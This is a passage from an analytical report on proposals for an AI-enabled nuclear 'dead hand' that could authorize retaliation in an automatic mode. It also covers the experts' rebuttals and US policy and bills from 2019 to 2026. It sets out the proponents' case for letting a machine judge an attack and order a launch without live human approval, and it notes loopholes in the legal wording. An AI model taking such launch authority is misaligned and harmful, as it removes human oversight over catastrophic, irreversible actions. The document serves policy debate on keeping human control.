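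They are also unclear about which attacks would trigger the system. Their description of automatic mode refers to "inbound weapons", but in their crisis example the president threatens an automatic response to "any strike against the United States". Sensors tracking a missile generally cannot detect whether its warhead is nuclear. A conventional attack on an American base might therefore set off a nuclear response unless the president had stored a scenario for such an attack and the system could recognize it.

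As a remedy, the system could have a counterpart to the Rational Behavior Model's "constraint", so that it referred an attack to a person when even the closest scenario differed too much from it. The president could also choose a default response to unfamiliar attacks. Referral would make a badly matched response less likely, but it would bring back the delay, and an enemy who knew about the rule could design an unusual attack to trigger it. A default would avoid the delay, but the president would have to choose it without knowing what kind of attack it would answer.

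### Switching, succession and recall

Lowther and McGiffin name only the president as able to switch the system to automatic. They do not say whether anyone else could switch it back, or how the system would confirm that the person giving the instruction was the president. If presidents switch to automatic only in a crisis, as in their example, the system will be in manual mode when an attack comes outside a crisis. If that attack killed the president, the system would not retaliate automatically, even though a massive surprise attack was the danger that most concerned the two men in 2019. A president could avoid this problem by leaving the system on automatic all the time, but then a false alarm on any ordinary day could start a war.

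Lowther and McGiffin also do not say what happens to the setting if the president dies after switching to automatic. They want the system to serve a similar purpose to Perimeter, which implies that the setting would stay on. If it lapsed, the system would fail when the country needed it. But the president's authority would by then have passed to a successor, so the system might carry out the dead president's choice while the successor was trying to reach the Pentagon with a different order. Including the vice president and other successors in the peacetime session would ease this problem, but Lowther and McGiffin mention only the president.

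The 2024 version does not discuss recall. Before the system acted, a president could presumably stop it by returning it to manual mode. After it had authorized a strike, an order to cancel would have to reach the crews in the few minutes before they launched. Commanders can call back a bomber, but not a ballistic missile in flight.

Lowther and McGiffin have kept discussing the subject but do not appear to have published a fuller design. In *Enhancing Decision-Making*, an episode of Lowther's podcast NucleCast, they again argued for an AI-enabled system with a dead hand. Their institute has its own podcast, The NIDS View, where Jonathan Cefalu, founder of the company Preamble, discussed making AI in NC3 more trustworthy in *Keeping AI Honest in Nuclear Command and Control* (2024). Another episode, *AI in NC3*, covers a proposal to assess the risks with a model like that of the civilian nuclear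 industry. The institute's journal, Global Security Review, published articles on command and control in October and December 2025, but these were by other writers and covered a battlefield intelligence system and cyberattacks.

Other writers still cite the proposal, often in its older form. Hirsh (2025) quoted the 2019 wording in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, published in Politico. Another article in War on the Rocks names Lowther and McGiffin as proponents of an American dead hand.

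### Has the president already decided?

Lowther and McGiffin write that their design "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority". That is accurate in manual mode, where the president can reject whatever the system recommends. In automatic mode, the system concludes that an attack is under way, classifies it, and selects and authorizes a response. Shanahan describes a growing international consensus that AI must never supplant human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a nuclear launch. Automatic mode seems to violate that principle, unless a judgment the president made months earlier counts as human judgment about the launch.

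The best reply available to Lowther and McGiffin is that it does count, because the president has already chosen the responses, after careful discussion with advisers, and then chosen to turn on automatic mode. The machine only has to identify which of the foreseen cases has occurred. A British submarine captain who opens the prime minister's letter of last resort is likewise carrying out someone else's decision. Lowther and McGiffin could add that a president who decides calmly in advance has more real control than one who decides on the phone in under ten minutes. This reply is strong for an attack that closely fits a stored scenario.

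They also offer an American precedent. Early B-52 bombers carried a device that would detonate their nuclear bombs if enemy defences disabled the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. There, too, a machine would carry out a decision people had already made. But a bomber under enemy fire was already on its way to attack, and the device only had to measure altitude, whereas a system in automatic mode would have to establish that a nuclear war had begun.

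Pre-delegation is a closer comparison. If the president gave a general the table of three scenarios, with instructions to work out which one had occurred and send the matching order, most people would say that the general held delegated nuclear authority, even though the president had written the table. A machine with the same instructions would seem to hold the same authority. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that a general has discretion, whereas a machine only applies rules. That is true, but it means that nobody would exercise discretion between the first warning and the order to launch.

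Discretion matters most when something has changed since the peacetime session. While the 210 missiles are in the air, the Russian president might phone to say that a mutinous commander fired them and that loyal troops have just arrested him. An American president might then hold back or choose a smaller response. In automatic mode, the call could not change the response unless the president could switch the mode off in time. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues in the journal Survival that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation, all of which he ties to human involvement, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language summary of his article.

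Brutzman and colleagues, who developed the Rational Behavior Model, would still hold a person responsible for whatever the machine did. "Algorithms cannot replace human responsibility," they write, and they want a single accountable individual behind each mission. They also expect that individual to understand every high-level sequence of tasks before authorizing the machine to act. A president who had approved the three responses but had never heard of *k* would not meet that standard in the submarine attack. Whoever set *k* would, in effect, have made the choice between hitting a few Russian bases and hitting the whole Russian military.

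## What the critics answered

Most of the specialists who replied to Lowther and McGiffin were willing to use AI somewhere in nuclear command but objected to letting a machine order a launch. They disagreed with one another about whether presidents are losing time to make decisions and about which uses of AI would be safe.

Luke O'Brien, an analyst and historian of weapons of mass destruction, rejected the whole case in War on the Rocks on September 11, 2019, less than four weeks after the original article appeared. He had studied information management and the control of nuclear escalation at the National Defense University. He argued that the strategic situation had not changed much, because Russia's new glide vehicles would give more warning than ordinary missiles and cruise missiles had been a danger for decades. He also argued that an automated system would be a mistake even if the situation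 had changed.

### Deciding with missing or false information

O'Brien begins with a case where AI would have helped. In 1962, the CIA had one photograph of the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base on the Kola Peninsula where American intelligence knew nuclear warheads were stored, and another of it unloading in Cuba shortly before the missile crisis. Analysts did not connect the two until January 1963, after the crisis. Software that connected them sooner could have warned American commanders, who were planning to bomb and invade Cuba, that nuclear warheads were probably already there.

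O'Brien considers it sensible for a machine to sort evidence for people, but not to choose a nuclear response. To control escalation, or keep a war from growing beyond what they intend, leaders need much more than a count of incoming missiles, including intelligence about the enemy, reports on the state of their own forces, and some idea of how badly their population has suffered. Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist, compared leaders who lack this information to navigators using "dead reckoning". A navigator who cannot see land or stars estimates the ship's position from its speed, heading and previous position, so any error carries forward into the next estimate.

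An enemy would try to make those estimates worse. O'Brien writes that before a crisis, an enemy has every incentive to flood American sensors with misleading data. Once fighting starts, it can attack the equipment that collects information and the networks that carry it, some of which are commercially owned. Lowther and McGiffin had conceded one difference between nuclear war and the game of Go, and O'Brien adds that Go players can see every stone on the board, even if they don't know their opponent's plans, while a computer's information in a war might be inaccurate.

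O'Brien's questions raise a dilemma. If the system stops whenever data is missing, an enemy can stop it by destroying sensors. If it continues without the data, it may act on a false picture, and he asks what advantage it would then have over the people it replaced.

Lowther and McGiffin agree with part of this. They warned in 2019 that "confusion and paralysis by information and misinformation" could follow an attack on the command system, and argued that the president should therefore decide beforehand how to respond. Deciding beforehand helps a leader who is confused about what to do, but it doesn't correct false information in an automated system.

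The objection matters less for a surprise attack than for one that comes during a war. If 200 missiles were launched without warning on an ordinary day, the satellites and radars would be intact, and a system with a stored response would only need to know how many missiles were coming and where they were going. After a week of conventional war, the enemy might have blinded some of those sensors and deceived others. Lowther and McGiffin give a nuclear crisis as an example of when a president might switch to automatic mode, but that is also when O'Brien expects the information to be worst. He admits that people would struggle too, but a person who realizes that the information is bad can wait for more.

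### Who would answer for the launch

O'Brien's other main objection would apply even to a machine that never misread an attack. He quotes a 1970s IBM training document, according to which a computer "can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. He writes that deciding on the deaths of millions has to remain a human role "no matter what comes".

The 2024 design suggests a reply that Lowther and McGiffin do not make. A president who chose the responses and then turned on automatic mode would be accountable for the launch, just as one who ordered it by phone would be. This reply is weaker for an attack that does not closely match any stored scenario, because a programmer's rule would then determine the response.

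Accountability could matter before a nuclear war, even if no court or electorate is left afterward to hold anyone to account, because someone who will have to live with a decision has a reason to question the evidence. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. Kallenborn (2022), in *Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons*, used the case to argue that with AI in control "all of us could be dead".

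The problem also arises when AI only supplies information and a person decides whether to launch. In January 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, held a public debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in NC3 (*PONI Live Debate*, 2025). Sarah Mineiro, founder of the company Tanagra Enterprises, argued that it should. Asked who would be responsible if the AI failed, she answered that the person making the decision is always responsible. The moderator, Heather Williams, then asked whether investigators could always trace responsibility when AI had supplied some of the information. "No. You would not," Mineiro said. A president could therefore be fully accountable for an order even if nobody was accountable for the false information that prompted it.

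### Granting the problem, rejecting the machine

*Bad Idea*, an earlier essay from the same institute, CSIS, is more moderate than O'Brien. Written around the end of 2019, it grants that Lowther and McGiffin's diagnosis "may be correct" but calls their prescription wrong. It argues that automating the launch removes people from the decision entirely. Lowther and McGiffin could object to "entirely", because the president would have approved the responses in advance. But nobody would be able to question the warning before the launch, and the essay's main evidence is a series of false alarms that people caught by doubting or double-checking their machines.

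The essay also discusses how confident a machine would have to be, using the example of a test in which Amazon's facial recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of 25,000 police photographs. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent instead of the 95 percent it recommended for police work. The essay leaves open whether 95 or 99 percent would be enough for a decision about nuclear weapons.

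No threshold would solve the problem, because a higher one makes the software report fewer false attacks but miss more real ones, improving "never" at the expense of "always". The percentage can also mislead. Software that reports 99 percent confidence is right 99 times in 100 only if its designers have checked its confidence against many known cases, and they have none of a nuclear missile attack.

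Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. It cites self-driving cars' trouble with jaywalkers and bad weather, but by the 2025 debate even Paul Scharre, who was arguing against Mineiro, acknowledged that such cars might already drive better than people. The title is also broader than the essay's argument, since it calls integrating AI with NC3 a bad idea while the text describes possible uses for AI in cyber defence and in supporting some decisions. The essay also describes the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, an American project of the late 1980s in which AI software with no launch authority turned intelligence on Soviet mobile launchers and other missile sites into plans for bomber crews.

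Scharre had already set out a fuller alternative with Depp, a colleague at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington research institute. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) argues that the United States should explicitly renounce dead hand systems and respond to new weapons by strengthening its second-strike capability. Depp and Scharre do see a role for AI in early warning.

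Lowther and McGiffin worried in 2019 that the country could lose its leaders in an attack, and a stronger second strike does not remove that danger. Depp and Scharre do not explain who would order retaliation if that happened. O'Brien addresses the problem more directly by suggesting ways to keep leaders alive and in contact with their forces.

In October 2019, Lowther contrasted his views with those of arms-control advocates who wanted a smaller arsenal and less spending on modernization. Opposition to automated launch extends well beyond those advocates. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Peters (2026) says the Pentagon should use large language models to study how wars escalate, but judges that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

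### How a machine can shape a human decision

Michael Klare's worry applies even if the United States never automates a launch. In *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2020) says that none of the Pentagon's plans resemble the machines of science fiction. He expects people to keep the final authority, but to use it after machines have assessed what the enemy is doing and narrowed down the possible responses.

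Software could skew a president's decision even in Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode. Suppose it gives the president three options for a nuclear strike and rates one of them best. The president can reject all three, but with a few minutes left, may not ask what the software left out, such as waiting for a second radar report or calling Moscow. Klare thinks leaders under stress may also trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias.

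Depp and Scharre cite a case in which people formally kept control of a weapon but lost it in practice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft. A human was in the loop both times, but the operators did not fully understand the highly automated system they were running. The accidents show that a rule requiring a human decision can be satisfied without anyone exercising much judgement, though they do not show how often officers would make such a mistake in a nuclear crisis.

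The wording on a screen could have a similar effect. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm that has learned to recognize a missile being fueled. An analyst who reads "fueling" may look for more evidence. The label "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion about the enemy's intentions that the images may not support, and officers further up the chain of command may never see the images.

Klare adds that errors could enter NC3 from outside. The Pentagon was then developing Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a network to gather data from sensors across the armed forces and quickly send combat units summaries of enemy positions. Its designers meant it mainly for conventional war, but General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that JADC2 and NC3 were "intertwined", although some parts of NC3 would have to stay separate.

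Klare infers that data from a conventional battle would flow automatically into the nuclear warning system and could make an enemy look more threatening than it was. A computer might mistake a routine troop rotation for preparation for an attack. Hyten's remarks support the connection between the two networks, but they do not establish how much data would pass without human review. The connection matters because a policy that covers only nuclear systems would miss an error that began in a conventional one.

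Klare's worst case is a "flash war", which he compares to a stock market crash caused by trading algorithms reacting to one another. One country's computers misread a move by another and order preparations for retaliation. The other country's computers detect the preparations and order their own, and so on until one side launches. Klare presents this as conceivable, and it would require governments to let computers order military preparations. A slower version could happen without that step if officers on both sides raised their forces' readiness on their computers' advice, each taking the other's response as proof that the advice was right.

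### Counting the systems that might use AI

Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener of Technology for Global Security, a think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area, complained about the quality of the debate. Reiner had served in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff. In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (2019), they wanted something better than "Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets". They argued that some kinds of AI were already part of NC3, so specialists should ask where to add more and at what risk.

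They tried to find out how much of NC3 might be affected. Outside estimates of its size ranged from 107 to 240 systems, and they identified about 99 from unclassified sources. After interviewing experts in AI and in NC3, they concluded that about 39 percent of the 99 were plausible candidates for deep learning, a technique in which layered networks of simple computing units learn patterns from data.

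Reiner and Wehsener write that "93-plus" systems might use deep learning. They do not show the calculation, but 39 percent of 240 is 93.6, so they seem to have applied their percentage to the highest estimate of the total. The lowest estimate would give about 42. Either figure is reliable only if the systems they could not identify resemble those they could. That is doubtful, since secrecy probably hides some kinds of system more than others. They also left out satellites and other space systems, which they consider prime candidates.

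Reiner and Wehsener name systems that are candidates for deep learning, but "candidate" does not mean that anyone had decided to use it. No designer they spoke to had mentioned such a plan. The systems are mostly for communication, including the standard radio room on American submarines, where deep learning might help to process signals. Reiner and Wehsener say explicitly that all of this together would not amount to an automated strategic response system.

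Their more useful contribution may be to ask how errors build up. If 93 systems each produced a wrong result once in a thousand uses, and their errors were independent, an operation that used each system once would have about a 9 percent chance of at least one error. Most such errors would do no harm, because an error like a garbled radio signal would not create a false report of an attack, and no single decision would depend on every system. But the errors might not be independent. Reiner and Wehsener ask what deep learning would mean for dual phenomenology. If similar software interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, one flaw could affect both.

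### How far the positions agree

| | Is the president's time shrinking? | AI in warning and support systems? | Automated launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Brien | No | Yes, as a decision aid | No |
| CSIS essay | Possibly | For some tasks | No |
| Klare | Yes | Only with great caution | No |
| Reiner and Wehsener | No verdict, but gaps in NC3 are a serious concern | Yes, where testing can show it is safe | Not needed |
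| Depp and Scharre | No verdict, but new weapons need an answer | Yes, including early warning | No |
| Mineiro, in the CSIS debate | No, an intercontinental missile still takes 25 to 30 minutes | Yes, almost everywhere | No |

Mineiro wanted machines to process warning data faster so that the president would have longer to think, but she did not want them to generate the response. Her answer on automated launch is telling because her job in the debate was to defend AI, and she admitted to exaggerating a little for the occasion. Neither she nor Scharre mentioned Lowther and McGiffin.

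Scharre called AI "a completely unreliable technology" that would be at its worst in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. He doubted that it would gain much useful time, since a president who did not trust the algorithm would face one more uncertainty. He accepted AI for particular tasks, such as identifying a mobile missile launcher in an image. But he said that a system to predict a surprise attack would be "a terrible application" because nobody has the data to build one.

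The debate also produced a good answer to Lowther's complaint that sceptics demand perfection from AI but not from people. Chris Andrews, a fellow at the National Defense University, made a similar point to Scharre, saying that the history of nuclear accidents seemed to show that human judgement needed help. Scharre agreed that simple automated checks could be useful. But he replied that self-driving cars had improved by driving on real roads and having accidents, and that nuclear command could not tolerate learning that way. People have no experience of nuclear war either, so Scharre's case depends on people being better than machines at applying what they know to a situation they have never faced.

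### What Lowther and McGiffin answered in 2024

Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 article in War on the Rocks does not mention O'Brien, the CSIS essay or Klare. It credits Jonathan Falcone and his co-authors, as well as Reiner and Wehsener, with addressing the difficulties of building an AI-enabled system, and it quotes Reiner and Wehsener's appeal for a technical debate. In the quoted sentence, Reiner and Wehsener criticize both people who dismiss the idea as crazy and the vagueness of calling for an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", Lowther and McGiffin's own phrase from 2019.

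The 2024 design addresses the second criticism with defined modes, a role for the president and a rule for handling disagreement between algorithms. It also partly answers the CSIS essay's complaint about removing people from the decision, because the president makes the choices in peacetime.

The rule that several algorithms must agree resembles a safeguard Depp and Scharre had raised two months earlier, when they asked whether the United States should require two independent AI systems with different algorithms, trained on different data. Lowther and McGiffin require different designs but don't mention different data. If every algorithm learned from the same missile tests, all of them might misread a launch that looked unlike those tests. They would then agree, and nobody would call for a human.

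When the algorithms disagree, a person has to step in. Depp and Scharre had warned against relying on people to do this, since someone who has watched a machine work for hours is unlikely to take over suddenly and get everything right. An alert that the algorithms disagree would make the task easier by showing the person that something was wrong, but the person would still not have much time to find out what.

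Lowther and McGiffin answer O'Brien's objection about missing information less fully. They point to dual phenomenology and say that the system should have no single point of failure, but they do not say what automatic mode would do if an enemy had already destroyed the satellites or the radars. If it referred the decision to a person, an enemy could prevent automatic retaliation by attacking the sensors first. If it continued with one kind of sensor, it would give up the dual-sensor check that they promise to keep.

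They do not discuss accountability or errors that reach NC3 from conventional networks, and they do not compare their system with the stronger second strike that Depp and Scharre prefer. The comparison with slices of Swiss cheese covers mistakes within one function, but not Reiner and Wehsener's question about mistakes that accumulate across many systems.

Lowther and McGiffin offer evidence that layers of protection can work. The United States has had about three dozen accidents involving nuclear weapons since 1950, they write, and none caused an accidental nuclear detonation, because the weapons had redundant safety features. Scharre draws the opposite lesson from much the same history, which he calls "terrifying". The record is good evidence about the safety devices inside bombs, since fires and crashes have tested them. But a system that authorizes retaliation would need protection against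 wrongly concluding that an attack had begun, and those accidents did not test that kind of protection.

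## How the US government responded, 2019 to 2026

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan gave the clearest official answer to Lowther and McGiffin within weeks of their first article. He was then director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for bringing AI into the armed forces. At a Georgetown University conference in September 2019, he said he had read the article. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he said, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*.

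Nuclear command and control was the one area of military AI where Shanahan said he would pause. But he told the audience that they would find "no stronger proponent" of military AI in the Department of Defense, and he expected the armed forces to use it in weapons. His centre had begun with low-risk projects, such as predicting when helicopter engines would break down, and planned to move on to intelligence analysis and targeting the next year.

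His answer was a conference remark and bound nobody. His centre also had no part in modernizing NC3, so other officials would decide how much AI went into it. General John Hyten, who led Strategic Command until late 2019, thought AI could play an important part in NC3. The two generals did not necessarily disagree, because AI can help process warning data without ordering a launch, but Hyten had been much closer to the decisions about NC3.

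Shanahan gave two reasons for caution. He called nuclear command and control "the ultimate human decision", which is a reason to keep machines out of it however good they become, and he mentioned "the immaturity of technology today", which is only a reason to wait. Lowther used this distinction a few weeks later, when he predicted that some of AI's limitations would be temporary. If immaturity were the main objection, the official answer could change as the technology improved.

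Breaking Defense also reported that the Pentagon's standard term was now "human on the loop" instead of "human in the loop". A person on the loop supervises a machine and can intervene, but the machine doesn't have to wait for approval. A president who had turned on the 2024 design's automatic mode, and could still turn it off, might be on the loop but would not be in it, because the system could authorize a strike before anyone approved it. Later nuclear policy therefore depended a good deal on which term officials chose.

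### The commitment of 2021 and 2022

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that Congress had created, published its final report in March 2021. The commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It wanted the affirmation included in the next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy.

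The commission's recommendation was advisory and covered only the launch decision. The commission was enthusiastic about using AI in the steps before that decision. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the commission's prediction that AI would make finding and hitting military targets "faster and more efficient." Kimball says the commission had both nuclear and conventional operations in mind.

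Someone who believed that the president had authorized the response in advance could accept the commission's principle and still build the system, even though the recommendation seems to rule out automatic mode.

The proposal is harder to reconcile with the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which requires a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Even if, as Lowther and McGiffin argue, the president has already decided, someone or something must still confirm that the attack is real, match it to a stored scenario, and transmit the order. Automatic mode would perform these critical actions without a person, which would violate the policy.

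Manual mode could comply with the policy if officers checked the warning before it reached the president, rather than only reading it off a screen. The policy also covers ending nuclear use, so a person would have to take part in any order to stop.

The United States made a similar promise to other governments that year, joining Britain and France in a working paper for the United Nations that pledged to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. The omission arguably makes the promise broader, since it also covers a machine that follows simple fixed rules. A device that launched missiles whenever it sensed a nuclear explosion and lost contact with Washington would break the promise even if it did not count as AI.

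Both texts are policy, though, and no court would enforce them, so they would forbid automatic mode only as long as a president chose to keep them. A later administration can write a new posture review without asking Congress, and the working paper is a political promise.

### Narrower wording abroad

The United States then tried to get more countries to accept the principle of human control. In February 2023, the State Department published a first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding practices for governments to endorse. One practice repeated the 2022 commitment almost word for word. The final version, published that November, does not mention nuclear weapons, according to Shanahan, who takes the omission as a sign that governments agree on human control more in principle than in practice.

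Removing the sentence did not change American policy, because the posture review still applied. But the final declaration contained no commitment on nuclear command, so a government that endorsed it could have built a system with an automatic mode without contradicting it.

President Biden obtained a commitment from China when he met President Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both leaders had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan describes the agreement as covering the "authorization or execution" of a launch, but the announced wording mentions only the decision. It also omits the work of informing that decision, which the American policy of 2022 includes.

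The statement was a joint political commitment, with no treaty and no means of verifying compliance. Verification would be especially difficult for the 2024 design, because the system would use the same satellites, radars and communications links in manual and automatic modes, and only a software setting would differ. An inspector could count missile silos but would learn little from the outside of a command centre. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would announce the change to automatic mode in a crisis, but an adversary would have to take the president's word for it.

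The Lima statement also does not rule out the defence that an automated system would only carry out a decision the president has already made. Few people would read the statement that way, but neither government has published a definition that excludes this reading.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States, under the Trump administration, voted against it. The US government had made its own promise of human control three years earlier, so the vote does not show that it wanted machines to launch nuclear weapons.

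### An instruction to agencies and a line in the law

In October 2024, the Biden administration turned its commitment into an instruction to agencies. A framework issued with its national security memorandum on AI barred them from, among other things, using AI to remove a human from the loop in actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Like the posture review, the ban covers warning and advice as well as the launch, and automatic mode would plainly breach it. The instruction was firmer than a declaration because officials have to follow it, but a president can replace it.

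Congress addressed the subject in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, an annual law that sets military policy and authorizes spending. The act, which Biden signed in December 2024, states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from those in command, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons.

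The provision is part of a statute, so it is harder to undo than an executive policy, but its content is weaker. It states a policy on what AI "should not" compromise and includes no ban or penalty. The principle of positive human action also protects the final steps more than the first ones. In automatic mode, launch crews would presumably still turn their keys after receiving a valid order. Lowther and McGiffin could then say that the president had made the decision and that people had taken positive action to execute it, even though a machine had judged the attack and issued the order in between.

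The protection for messages from command authorities might give opponents a better argument. Crews check a coded message to confirm that it comes from someone entitled to send it. If a machine could produce a valid message on its own, crews could confirm that the message was authentic but not that a person had sent it. A lawyer could argue that this compromises a safeguard, but Congress did not say so, and its wording does not address the quality of warning data.

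### AI in Strategic Command's own work

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, described a larger role for AI in nuclear work. He told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" but would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Shanahan cites this testimony as an example of the clear public statements he wants from nuclear states.

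Cotton's testimony is less clear as a rule than the 2022 policy. A machine can be subordinate to a president's authority while it carries out instructions the president gave months ago, and Lowther and McGiffin would describe automatic mode in roughly those terms. Cotton was telling Congress how his command intended to use AI, and he had no reason to write a definition that would settle the argument over their design. His testimony covers advice more than launch, and it encourages the use of AI for advice.

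Kimball found a stronger claim from Cotton's successor, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" (US Strategic Command) and helped to analyse and interpret large streams of data. He connected this to the Pentagon's effort to build an "AI-first" workforce. In 2019 Shanahan's centre had stayed out of NC3 modernization. By 2026 the command responsible for nuclear operations depended on AI for part of its ordinary work, although analysing data is very different from having authority to launch.

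Cotton had also said in October 2024 that AI and data analysis could allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to the Arms Control Association. Michael Klare had worried in 2020 that such a connection could let a mistake about a conventional battle affect assessments of the nuclear situation. Kimball thinks that working faster may weaken human oversight of the plans prepared for a president as well as of the final decision. For example, a planner who reviews twenty machine-generated options in an hour may give each one less thought than a planner who wrote two.

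The rule against removing people from nuclear decisions seems to have survived the change of administration. In a June 2026 article on several new bills, MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, listed the rule among AI restrictions "already reflected in DOD policy", though a news summary cannot establish how officials would interpret it in a hard case. Several members of Congress wanted to make the rule law.

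### The bills of 2026

In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House, one of them a Republican, tried to pass a law banning automated nuclear launch. Three Democratic senators introduced bills with nuclear clauses between March and June 2026, during a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous lethal weapons. Its objections were not mainly about nuclear command, but the dispute made limits on military AI an active topic in Congress.

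In the U.S. Senate, Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026, Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on June 2, and Adam Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act on June 8. The Senate Armed Services Committee then approved its own AI provisions as part of the draft defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on June 10. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces those provisions mainly to a bill that two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier.

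| Proposal | Nuclear use that it would ban | Warning and advice | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Using AI to authorize a launch | Outside the ban | Forbidden |
| Gillibrand | Using AI to select nuclear targets, or to execute a launch or detonation | Warning outside the ban; choosing targets inside it | Forbidden, since the choice of response settles the targets |
| Schiff | Removing people from decisions on nuclear use | Covered only if assessing the attack counts as part of the decision | Probably forbidden |
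| Senate committee | Using AI or autonomy for a decision to initiate a launch or detonation | Outside the ban | Probably forbidden |

The committee's language matters most because the Republican majority accepted it into a bill that Congress must take up every year. According to the Arms Control Association, it would "categorically prohibit" using AI and autonomy for a decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. By including autonomy, the committee avoided an argument over what counts as AI. Lowther and McGiffin's stored scenarios are close to a table of rules, and a programmer might say that looking up an answer in a table isn't AI. The system would still be autonomous if it acted on the answer by itself.

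The word "decision" could still be read to allow automatic mode, however, if that mode only carries out a choice the president has already made. The stronger reading is that a peacetime choice is conditional, because the president has said what to do if a certain attack comes, and the launch begins only when the system determines that it has come. That determination initiates the launch in any ordinary sense of "initiate". Congress could remove the doubt by requiring a person to order the launch after the warning arrives.

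The 2022 policy doesn't need that change because it also covers the actions around the decision. A statute with the committee's wording would therefore be narrower than the existing policy, though more durable. If a later administration dropped the policy and followed only the statute, it could let AI assess an attack and recommend a response without an officer checking either, as long as the president gave the order.

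### Targets, tests and the power to build

The Gillibrand bill goes further than the committee by banning AI from selecting nuclear targets. This could affect even the 2024 design's manual mode. Suppose a president chooses to answer a small Russian attack by striking a similar number of Russian bases. If planners have already named the bases, the software only finds the matching plan, and Lowther and McGiffin could argue that people selected the targets. If the software works out which bases to hit based on which American missiles have survived, it is selecting targets, and the bill would forbid it.

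Gillibrand's clause might also stop projects that have nothing to do with a dead hand. One example is a modern version of the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, the 1980s software that made plans for bomber crews. The committee's language would allow it, but Gillibrand's would probably ban the part that chose what to attack. Whether that ban is a good idea depends on how much a president can question a list of targets with only a few minutes to read it.

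Gillibrand would deal with other AI in nuclear command through checks. Her bill's definition of a "high-consequence" application includes uses related to NC3 that the secretary of defense designates as posing heightened risk. Before the Pentagon put such an application into service, an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to find in writing that it met a list of requirements. They include:

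- realistic testing, including against an adversary's interference where feasible
- a written account of the system's assumptions, limitations and ways of failing
- clear procedures for operators to override or shut it down
- a fallback in case it fails or behaves abnormally

These requirements would address several weaknesses in the 2024 design. The programmers would have to write down how the system measures the "closest" scenario, so a senior official could see a choice that might otherwise be visible only in the code. The bill also requires an accountable decision-maker with the "authority and practical ability" to stop the system, and a president on the way to a shelter might have the authority but no practical way to use it.

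The Gillibrand bill requires senior approval for using AI in nuclear target selection and launch, but a later section bans the same uses outright. The ban would presumably prevail, so the approval requirement would have no effect on those uses. The drafters may have wanted a second barrier in case Congress later weakened the first.

The bill also says that the Pentagon may not "develop, procure, field, or employ" most autonomous weapons, but its nuclear clause says only that it may not "use" AI for targeting or launch. Read literally, the nuclear clause would let engineers build a system with an automatic setting and leave it switched off until a crisis. Opponents could invoke the autonomous-weapons ban, but Lowther and McGiffin might answer that a system whose orders go to human crews is not an autonomous weapon.

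The committee's wider framework would also require covered systems to let people intervene, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and record how they selected targets. It would create a central record of failures and near misses, which might reveal patterns that no single unit could see. The office that would have to test these systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so its nuclear ban was an exception in a bill that mostly promotes the technology.

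Any such law might raise the question of how the Constitution divides power over nuclear use. The committee's clause probably avoids the hardest version of that question, because it would limit which tools the Pentagon can use to reach or carry out a decision but leave the president free to order a launch. A law requiring the president to get Congress's permission first would be much easier to challenge.

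### Whether the ban would reach the final act

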